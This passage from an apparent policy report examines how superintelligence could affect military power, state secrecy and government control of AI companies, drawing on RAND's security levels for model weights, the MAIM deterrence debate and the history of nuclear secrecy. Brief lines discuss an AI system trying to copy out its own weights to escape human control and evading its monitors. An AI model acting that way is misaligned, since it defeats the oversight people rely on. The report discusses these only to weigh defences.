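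This depends on defenders installing repairs promptly. If only half of all machines receive them, the expected number of flaws usable against a typical machine is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*/2), which keeps rising, from 9.5 to 37.5 to 49.5 at the same three values of *p*. A hospital that can't switch off its scanners for an update, or a navy whose ships are at sea for months, could leave that many machines unrepaired. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws as they write more code.

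The result also changes if only one side has the better tool. If a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 90% of them while the defender finds 10%, the attacker can expect to use 81. That is nine times as many as when both sides find 90%. A cyber command would therefore value the tool much more if its rivals didn't have it.

### Reading intercepts and images

Intelligence agencies collect more messages and pictures than their analysts can look at. A system that understood every language and ran continuously could go through all of them and connect a shipping invoice with a satellite photograph another department had filed years earlier.

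The value of filtering intercepted messages depends heavily on the error rate, because important messages are rare. An agency might intercept 10 million messages, of which 100 matter. A filter that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would leave analysts with about 10,100 messages, fewer than 1% of which matter. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, they would have about 200 to read, and half would matter. Better judgement therefore makes the same intercepts much more useful, without any new antennas or satellites.

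Even a better analyst can't read information that the agency never collected or the enemy never wrote down. Fearon describes a general who chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in a private room. No intelligence could predict the choice before the order went out. He also thinks that strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect essential messages from AGI. A state that feared such a system could return to paper and couriers for its most important secrets, but it would then coordinate everything else more slowly.

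Few public measurements of this use exist, because agencies keep both the messages and their own error rates secret. The main argument for it is that the work consists largely of reading and comparing.

### Designing weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists what advanced AI would produce according to people who expect it to give a decisive advantage, including new weapons of mass destruction, billions of drones, and defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. All of these must be designed before they can be built, and a superintelligence would presumably be excellent at designing them.

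Turning a design into a weapon takes longer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI might affect the chance that a state builds a nuclear weapon undetected. It combines three scenarios for AI progress, ranging from a plateau at the level of a capable graduate student to a massive acceleration, with two scenarios for detection technology. It assumes that AI quickly shortens design work, but that physics and the supply of material set a minimum total time. Even with that minimum, the risk of a hidden programme in the model rises steeply if governments wait more than about three years to invest heavily in better detectors. The scenarios are illustrative, so the three-year figure reflects the model's assumptions.

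A biological weapon needs much less industry than a nuclear one, which is why it appears so often in warnings about AI. Mitre describes AGI as a possible "malicious mentor" that could explain the steps to a beginner, although he notes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. Governments have less reason than terrorists to want such help. Fearon points out that a state which releases a disease has to stop its own population from catching it and fear retaliation. He allows that AGI might reduce the risk to the state's own population by designing pathogens that affect only chosen targets.

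With conventional weapons, the obstacles are organisational as well as physical. In Fearon's example, AGI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but people with conflicting interests and private information must still build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, training and tactics. He concludes that the most important military effect of AGI may come from whichever country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. His conclusion resembles Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

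### Command and autonomous forces

Commanders have to make decisions faster than the enemy can respond. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre discussed a "battlefield singularity", the point at which machines would both fight large-scale wars and make the decisions. An army that insisted on human approval would then be too slow to compete, so even a cautious government could hand over control for fear of being outpaced.

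Weisiger doubts that better decisions would win wars as often as people expect, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest defender will guard the right road half the time, no more often than a poor one. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The German plan relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. A superintelligence might have found the same plan or a better one, but either would still have been a gamble.

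Most commanders perform well below the theoretical limit, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Many logistics problems, such as deciding which trucks to repair first, involve little enemy deception. But Fearon argues that it would be hard even to tell whether AGI forecast a future war better than a human staff, because there would be no data from earlier versions of that war.

Machines could also change what an army consists of. ScienceBlog's *Next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND analysis of what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in warfare. In its central example, 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better aircraft, according to a mathematical model that dates from the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Frederick Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength is

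quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Numbers count for more than quality because a larger force has more guns and spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. Against 950 drones, a force of 95 aircraft would need each aircraft to be 100 times as effective as a drone just to match them. Trained pilots are scarce, so air forces have had good reason to give each one the best aircraft available. If software can fly the aircraft, the size of the force is limited by how many drones a country can build.

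The law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, which isn't true of forces spread along a front. Weisiger expects the need for replacements to limit even an army directed by AGI. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and firepower is so intense that no system survives for long near the front.

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in ground combat once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes that more dangerous. He takes seriously one exception, in which one side removes every enemy intrusion from its own networks and disables the other side's communications at the same time. Its ordinary forces might then become much more effective, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

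### Persuasion and deception

A superintelligence that could talk to millions of people individually might turn a population against its government or persuade an officer to disobey orders. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, takes this idea furthest, describing how a "phantasmal war" might emerge in which the destruction of social cohesion and shared reality does more damage than bombs. The scenario is speculative, so it is better evidence of what a military publisher considers worth printing than of what AI can do.

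Weisiger replies that no wording would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that a message came from an enemy machine might also resist more stubbornly. Both points are plausible for a campaign that tries to convert a whole country. They are less reassuring about a patient effort to recruit a single clerk, or about a campaign that tries only to spread distrust, which Fearon thinks is already happening without much help from AI.

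Deceiving another military may be easier than persuading its population, because making the enemy unsure what is real can be enough. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) raised the possibility that deception would be AI's most important military use. It would help the side that is trying to hide, since a system that can pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image could also work out what a dummy launcher has to look like. The most serious dispute about the military value of superintelligence is whether it could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, which depends partly on whether it is easier to find real launchers or to make convincing dummies.

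### Hidden nuclear forces

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. That is why the large nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and some also put them on trucks. Fearon illustrates how much protection this gives with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of that of the United States, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had another as an ally, but it can now deter an invasion on its own.

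If a superintelligence could remove that protection, it would be the wonder weapon that governments fear. To remove it, the superintelligence would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against whatever the enemy launched.

Faster analysis could considerably narrow the search for mobile missiles. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile needs 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts take six hours to notice the launcher in a satellite image, it could be up to 260 kilometres away when the missile lands. The possible area is then about 212,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Great Britain. If AI detects the launcher immediately, the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, less than a hundredth as large. Roads and terrain would reduce it further.

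But the AI can't shorten the missile's flight. To shrink the area any more, the attacker would need to track the launcher continuously and update the missile's course in flight, or station weapons closer. Either would require new satellites, aircraft or missiles, which the other side might see being built. This problem is worse with submarines, because software can extract more from a faint signal but can't analyse a sound that never reached a sensor.

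An attacker would also have to find almost everything. Suppose each launcher independently has a 99% chance of being found and destroyed. The chance of destroying all *n* launchers is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 launchers and 13% for 200. At 95% per launcher, an attack on 200 would almost certainly leave some intact. A country with a small arsenal therefore has much more to fear from better searching than Russia does, and it could respond cheaply by building more launchers or decoys.

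The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the command network might temporarily or permanently disable all the launchers at once, which could matter more than finding them one by one. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Nuclear command systems already have some air gaps, and a frightened state could make them more thorough. Fearon concedes that he isn't sure what anyone could do if AGI could get around an air gap by blackmailing or brainwashing the people inside, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems.

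Fearon's argument about testing seems the hardest to overcome. A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work on the first attempt, and no one can rehearse it against a real enemy. A superintelligence might estimate that its plan had a 98% chance of success, but a president would have no way to check the estimate and could lose several cities if it was wrong. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. This claim is stronger but less secure, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an attacker might manage with good approximations.

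Missile defence faces similar obstacles and gives the enemy even more ways to respond. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Missiles programmed before launch don't need a radio link that the defender could hijack. A state that lost confidence in missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's ports, or hide them there in advance. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

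Weisiger reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps. He finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one successful retaliation would be intolerable.

These are strong reasons to expect large arsenals to keep deterring invasion for as long as their owners can adapt. Adapting takes time, though. A navy needs years to build a submarine, and Fearon admits that the speed of adaptation would depend on politics and organisation. If a superintelligence improved an attacker's prospects within months, the defender might be vulnerable until its countermeasures were ready. The attacker would also need time to build new hardware, so the danger would be greatest from methods that needed little or none, such as better analysis of existing images combined with a cyberattack.

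Fearon and Weisiger also address a narrower question than whether governments would want the system. They show that a leader should not be confident enough to launch a first strike. A general staff might still value the system highly for lesser purposes, such as reducing the number of missiles that would get through in a war that had already begun, or learning how exposed its own submarines were. And nuclear weapons don't protect the many countries that have none, or settle disputes over territory that neither side would risk its cities for.

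### Acting on a belief about AGI

Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, share the worry of Rendall and colleagues that a state could attack because it mistakenly fears losing its deterrent. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, blames the speed of the competition and wants agreed safety and security standards with outside verification.

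The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that a quick and fairly transparent transition to AGI would be less dangerous than a slow one, because it would shorten the period when states know that AGI may be coming but can't tell how far a rival has got. She also hopes that AGI would help governments to foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and so avoid wars that neither side wants. Governments would have to share some of what they know to get that benefit, and if the prediction about restriction is right, they will do the opposite. Kreps acknowledges that a state that is open about its progress could lose out to a more secretive one.

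Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would give military systems distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. It is less clear why an intelligence agency would watermark a system whose value depends on secrecy.

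In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making a country's AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it, much as protected missiles helped to stabilise the Cold War. Officials may disagree about how large an advantage AGI would bring. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found uncertainty about the technology deep enough to support incompatible visions of the future. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that people may not recognise a superintelligence for some time after it exists, especially if it doesn't resemble a human mind. A government might then have one for months and use it only for routine work such as summarising reports.

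The uses that depend mostly on thinking would probably come first, because a ministry could start on them with the computers it already had. The table ranks them all from most to least dependent on thinking. The ratings are rough judgements based on the mechanisms and obstacles for each use.

| Use | Dependence on thinking | Dependence on factories, sensors and time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
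| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Very high | Low | Air gaps, active defenders and prompt repairs |
| Processing intercepts and images | Very high | Low to medium | Material that was never collected or that strong encryption protects |
| Persuasion and deception | High | Low to medium | People's interests and distrust; dummy equipment for deceiving armies |
| Planning and command | High | Medium | Hidden information and unpredictable enemies |
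| Weapons research and design | High for the design, low for the rest | High | Materials, testing and production |
| Autonomous forces | Medium | Very high | Building and replacing the machines |
| Locating submarines and mobile missiles | Medium | Very high | Sensor coverage, missile flight time and decoys |
| Missile defence | Low to medium | Very high | Interceptors, realistic testing and other means of delivery |

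## Why military value would lead to secrecy and state control

An AI system that found software flaws or sorted intercepts better than anything a government's rivals had would be most useful to that government if the rivals could not copy, prepare for or attack it. Officials would therefore have reasons for secrecy even if the system posed no threat to other countries' submarines. Ordinary companies find it hard to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, so these reasons for secrecy also tend to lead to state control.

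### Four pressures towards secrecy

Someone who steals a model's weights gets nearly the whole asset, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn how to make it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: chips to run the model, and its architecture, which the weights may reveal. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for running a model on 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. At those prices, a thief could generate about 12 trillion words for what the training cost. The owner keeps its copy and may not notice the theft, and nobody can take back the stolen copy.

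RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are harder to protect than model weights, which are files in known places, because they exist in messages, experiments and people's heads as well as in files. An engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. To protect them, a laboratory has to control whom it hires, whom those people talk to and what they publish.

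A software flaw loses its value once the target repairs it, so whoever finds one has a reason to keep it secret. Flaws in widely used software are expensive to find, but RAND notes that a state can exploit the same one repeatedly at little extra cost, apart from the risk of exposing it. If each use has a probability *q* of exposing the flaw, the holder can expect 1/*q* uses, which is 20 when *q* is 5% and 5 when it is 20%. Publicity about the tool that found the flaw could reduce its value just as much, since it would encourage software makers to search with similar tools. Secrecy matters less when targets are slow to install repairs. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware exploited flaws that had been made public between 2010 and 2012, but a rival's general staff is likely to install repairs sooner than those victims did.

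Public test results help rivals decide what to build. Suppose a ministry is considering a $1 billion research programme that would be worth $3 billion if it worked. If the ministry puts the chance of success at 25%, the expected value is $750 million and it declines. If a foreign company's published results raise that estimate to 80%, the expected value rises to $2.4 billion and the programme becomes worth funding, even though the results reveal no methods. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less than American frontier models. Every other developer also learned from the release that a cheaper route existed.

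A visible lead can make its holder a target for sabotage or attack. A government that fears this gains by looking weaker than it is. Arnold suggests that China, for example, might spread false information to understate its progress. But understatement will not protect a government if rivals come to treat every modest claim as a trick.

### What it takes to keep weights from a state

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

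| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and indiscriminate attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
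| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

If each security layer independently stopped 70% of attempts, 9% would get through two layers, 0.8% through four and less than 0.01% through eight. Real layers are rarely so independent. A bribed administrator might hold the keys to several, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server would let an attacker bypass them all.

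The hardware limits on data transfer at SL4 rely on the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes would take a thief 23 days at one megabyte a second, but more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure very useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

To meet SL5, a company would have to keep its model's weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Engineers could not plug an outside device into that network even to fix a critical fault. The company would have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, and protect the model as the US government protects its most sensitive intelligence. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably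 require help from the national security community.

No developer is publicly known to have reached SL5 since then. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called security at most laboratories remarkably lax. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision of detailed requirements for the top level, so two years after RAND described the goal, specialists were still working out what developers should build. Some experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

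A company facing such an operation has good reasons to ask its own government for help. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company can't test its defences against methods it has never heard of, but an intelligence agency may know those methods from using them itself. A government can also check job applicants against secret records, arrest spies and threaten the countries that sent them.

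This help gives the state influence over the company, because its agencies can reject the staff they vet and refuse to certify new data centres. The state may also be a threat to the company's security. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

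### "Superintelligence Strategy"

States that can't keep up with a rival's AI project may try to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is built around that possibility and combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time.

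The case for deterrence starts from the premise, shared by Katzke and Futerman, that rivals have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeds. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on data centres and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt.

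Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and depend on fragile supply chains for chips. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people doing the research. To keep the standoff stable, states would explain in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. An AI might examine a rival's code and report only whether the code complied with an agreement.

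Nonproliferation targets terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips the way they track fissile material, and protect model weights from theft. They would also give AI companies incentives to block malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order refuse to supply known pathogens. The United States and China could cooperate on this despite their rivalry, since neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a model that can help design a virus.

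Competitiveness means adopting AI faster and more successfully than rivals. States would use AI in weapons and military command, and make advanced chips at home to rely less on Taiwan. They would also write laws for AI agents and limit the political disruption from automation.

The plans for deterrence and for protecting weights conflict, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to observe and damage each other's projects, and SL5 would keep out foreign observers as well as thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore prioritise security against terrorists and insiders, at about SL3 or SL4. They also advise against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Rivals could easily find and attack its data centres, and many researchers at American laboratories have family or other ties to rival countries and would not get security clearances. Their strategy gives security agencies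 a large role but rejects the most secretive and centralised projects.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics of MAIM object that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. A fully automated laboratory would be a clear case, but a foreign government would find it harder to judge one like Anthropic, where AI has sped up research that people still control. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though rivals don't know how much damage would bring a nuclear response. But everyone would notice an attack on the grid, whereas a laboratory could hand over its research to machines gradually.

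Arnold mainly objects that rivals can't see enough of each other's work. Satellites can photograph data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more than another building, and the research takes place in many laboratories. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts would detect this 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when the rival was not close. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct. A government that rated the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of starting a conflict at 20 might still attack, because attacking would seem worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm was correct exceeded 20%.

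Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would improve that information. This is a fair point, but the inspections require states to reveal what the four pressures encourage them to hide, and each state would prefer the other to disclose first.

It is also unclear whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state which abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated interference would slow the project, force its owner to spend money on defences and steer the work away from the riskiest methods. They think a state expecting this interference would give up its bid for dominance, but their argument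 better supports the weaker claim that sabotage would delay the project.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, arguing that sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace to its source. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on prevention, so the target doesn't need to know who attacked it. That is true if the sabotage works, but a cyberattack that closes one data centre for a week does little harm to a developer with a dozen others. The attacker may then have to choose between giving up and using missiles.

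At that point the conflict could escalate into a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but China, unlike Iran, could destroy American cities in response. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would come to see a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. The state under attack would probably disagree, especially if it believed its data centres were training a medical model.

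*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies an assumption behind an earlier proposal to bomb data centres that violate an international agreement, namely that there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on much the same assumption, which cheaper training methods would make less likely to hold. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller similarly emphasise resilience, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want AI industries to remain vulnerable.

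Even if MAIM would be unstable, Hendrycks and Khoja offer a good reason to expect governments to prepare for sabotage. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands routinely plan to disrupt it. They need no special belief in superintelligence to add AI laboratories to their targets. Planning sabotage is much cheaper and less dangerous than carrying it out, so the plans alone are weak evidence that a government would attack.

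### Powers the US government already has

Congress wrote none of the main federal powers over technology companies with superintelligence in mind, but several could apply to it.

Export controls affect a company's daily work the most. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and can impose that requirement on a single firm by letter. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so a laboratory with many foreign researchers might need licences before its own staff could work together. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Export law is weaker against models that anyone can download, because it generally exempts published information. It also doesn't restrict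 what an American company does with its American staff and customers.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill orders that the government considers necessary for national defence before they serve other customers. The president can also direct scarce goods and services, which might include computing power, to defence needs, and demand information from industry. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act to make developers report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Regulations under the Act generally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so it is unclear whether the government could make a developer remove a model's safeguards or hand over a system the developer had never sold. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

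Procurement law allows the Pentagon to keep a company out of sensitive systems if it judges that an adversary could use the company's product for sabotage or spying. The Pentagon invoked this power in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Exclusion costs the company government revenue and may lead defence contractors to drop its products from their government work, but it does not stop the company from building a more powerful model or selling it to private customers such as banks. For a developer with little government business, damage to its reputation may be a larger threat than the lost sales.

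Officials can usually classify a company's research only if it is done under a government contract. The executive order that governs classified information limits them to information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. Older laws on atomic energy and secret inventions can also apply to some privately funded research. A developer that accepts a classified contract agrees to government rules on buildings, staff and foreign ownership. If it mixes the classified work with its main research, those rules may come to apply across the company.

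### Control without ownership

Together, these powers could give the state a great deal of control over a company that remained private. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called this soft nationalisation in a 2024 paper of that name. They thought a full takeover was legally, politically and practically unlikely because the AI industry was too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. They expected officials to use one means of influence after another as security concerns grew, and to consider outright ownership only as a last resort.

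A developer might first let the government test its models. Later it might accept security rules in return for a large contract, then need clearances for staff working on the contract, and finally need permission to release a new model. Its shareholders would own the company throughout. But if officials could decide who worked there, what it published and who bought its products, ownership would mainly determine who received the profits.

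This account is more realistic than one of sudden seizure, but ordinary regulation could be mistaken for evidence of it. Governments also inspect aircraft makers and drug companies, and people don't usually see that as a step towards nationalising them. Testing the account would require checking whether security agencies gained influence as models became more dangerous, and whether they could overrule the companies on important decisions. If officials kept relaxing their demands while models improved, that would be evidence against it.

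Officials might not need to invoke any power formally. A few could visit each leading laboratory, ask to be kept informed and say that everyone would prefer to avoid a public fight. Export law is broad enough to make a threat of prosecution credible. A company that had told investors its system would transform the world would have trouble convincing a judge that it had never considered military uses. On this argument, existing law is enough for the state to take control, and control depends mainly on when officials begin to take the technology seriously.

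That may be right about cooperation, because few companies want a long fight with the government, but it is less convincing about compulsion. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company could also challenge a broad reading of export law. American officials have much less influence over a laboratory in another country. And if progress were very fast, officials might become convinced only after the weights had spread.

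### The costs of state control

The case for state control includes safety as well as military advantage. Fewer projects mean fewer chances for someone to steal a model or lose control of it. If ten independent projects each had a 5% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. With two projects it would be about 10%. But reducing the number of projects helps only if the remaining ones don't become much riskier. If a race between two governments raised each project's risk to 25%, the total would be about 44%.

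State control would also concentrate power. A company with a superintelligence would be dangerous, but a government would also have police, courts and an army. In a democracy, legislators and journalists normally help stop officials from misusing these institutions, but they can't do that if they don't know what the system can do or who instructs it. Private control has a similar problem, though a legislature may at least have the right to question a general. Whether state control would be more accountable than private control therefore depends on how much of the programme the legislature could see.

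*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, concentrates on the economic costs. Its author, Adam Thierer, uses "soft nationalisation" more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke, to mean state shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that economies discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears for free speech if governments control systems that people use to find and express ideas. He would address concerns about AI through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

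His argument is strong for products whose uses nobody can predict, since thousands of customers will think of more uses than one ministry can. It is weaker for a system that reads foreign intercepts, which has one customer with a clear idea of what it wants. Even where secrecy does slow research, a government might accept the delay. Suppose a country is 12 months ahead of its rival, but theft would cut that lead to two months and keep it there. Strict secrecy stops the theft but slows the country's research by 20%. Its lead after *t* months is then 12 − 0.2*t*, which stays above two months for just over four years. Secrecy would therefore help only if the race ended within that time, and officials who expected superintelligence soon would be likely to choose it.

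### Where secrecy helps safety and where it harms it

Protecting a model's weights serves both military and safety goals, since a terrorist with a stolen copy could get help that the developer's own service would block. Some of the same defences could also help contain a system that tried to escape human control. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a building makes it harder for either a spy or the model itself to copy the weights out.

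Secrecy about what a model can do and how it fails is more harmful. Outside researchers can't check a test they haven't seen, and a laboratory that discovers a dangerous fault can't warn competitors whose models may share it. Even security specialists need some openness. RAND published its security levels partly because one company's idiosyncratic view of security could have consequences far beyond it, and policymakers needed a shared way to judge whether defences were adequate.

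Some information is hard to classify because it helps both defenders and attackers. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors would help other laboratories improve theirs, but would also show a foreign agency which controls to attack. A government could clear a few independent experts to see the evidence and publish their conclusions without the details, much as METR published a redacted assessment of Anthropic. The public would then have to trust the experts without being able to check their conclusions. This would also do little to help a foreign laboratory with the same fault, and the next accident might happen there.

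## How states treated earlier strategic technologies

Governments have handled powerful dual-use technologies before, so we can check whether officials behaved as the theories predict. This section covers nuclear energy, cryptography, satellite navigation, the internet and biological weapons. For each one, we ask whether states weaponised the technology, whether they restricted it, how long the restriction lasted and what ended it. States found military or intelligence uses for all five, but their restrictions ranged from lifelong secrecy to almost none.

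### Nuclear energy

Scientists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before any government did. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction could power a bomb, and in early 1939 he asked colleagues abroad not to publish their measurements. A French team published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Katja Grace, found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, although they probably contributed to the stricter censorship that followed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that this censorship had removed papers on fission from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

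The United States weaponised fission as soon as it could. It tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then put the technology under a new government commission, which owned the fissile material and the plants that made it. The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment it existed unless the commission released it, whereas other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Read literally, the Act made a physicist's own work on bomb design a state secret, even if the physicist had no government job. In 1979 the government relied on this reading to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the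 hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the category could bind private citizens.

The American monopoly lasted four years. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, using a design that spies had passed on before the war ended. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even under the security of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. The 1946 Act also shut out Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Congress relaxed the Act in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear power industry, and again in 1958 to let the government share weapons information with Britain.

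Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though many more have physicists who could design one. Most of those other states lack enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants to make. Restricting these materials has therefore worked much better than restricting knowledge of how to design a weapon.

A small stockpile also limited the usefulness of the monopoly. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, too few for its planners to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union quickly. A state with the only superintelligence could run more copies as fast as it could obtain chips, so it might gain much more from a four-year lead.

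American officials considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan, which they presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of fissile material and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have a guarantee of safety", in a speech quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The episode is some evidence that restriction by one state isn't inevitable, but the plan failed, and the government that offered it expected to lose its monopoly eventually.

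### Cryptography

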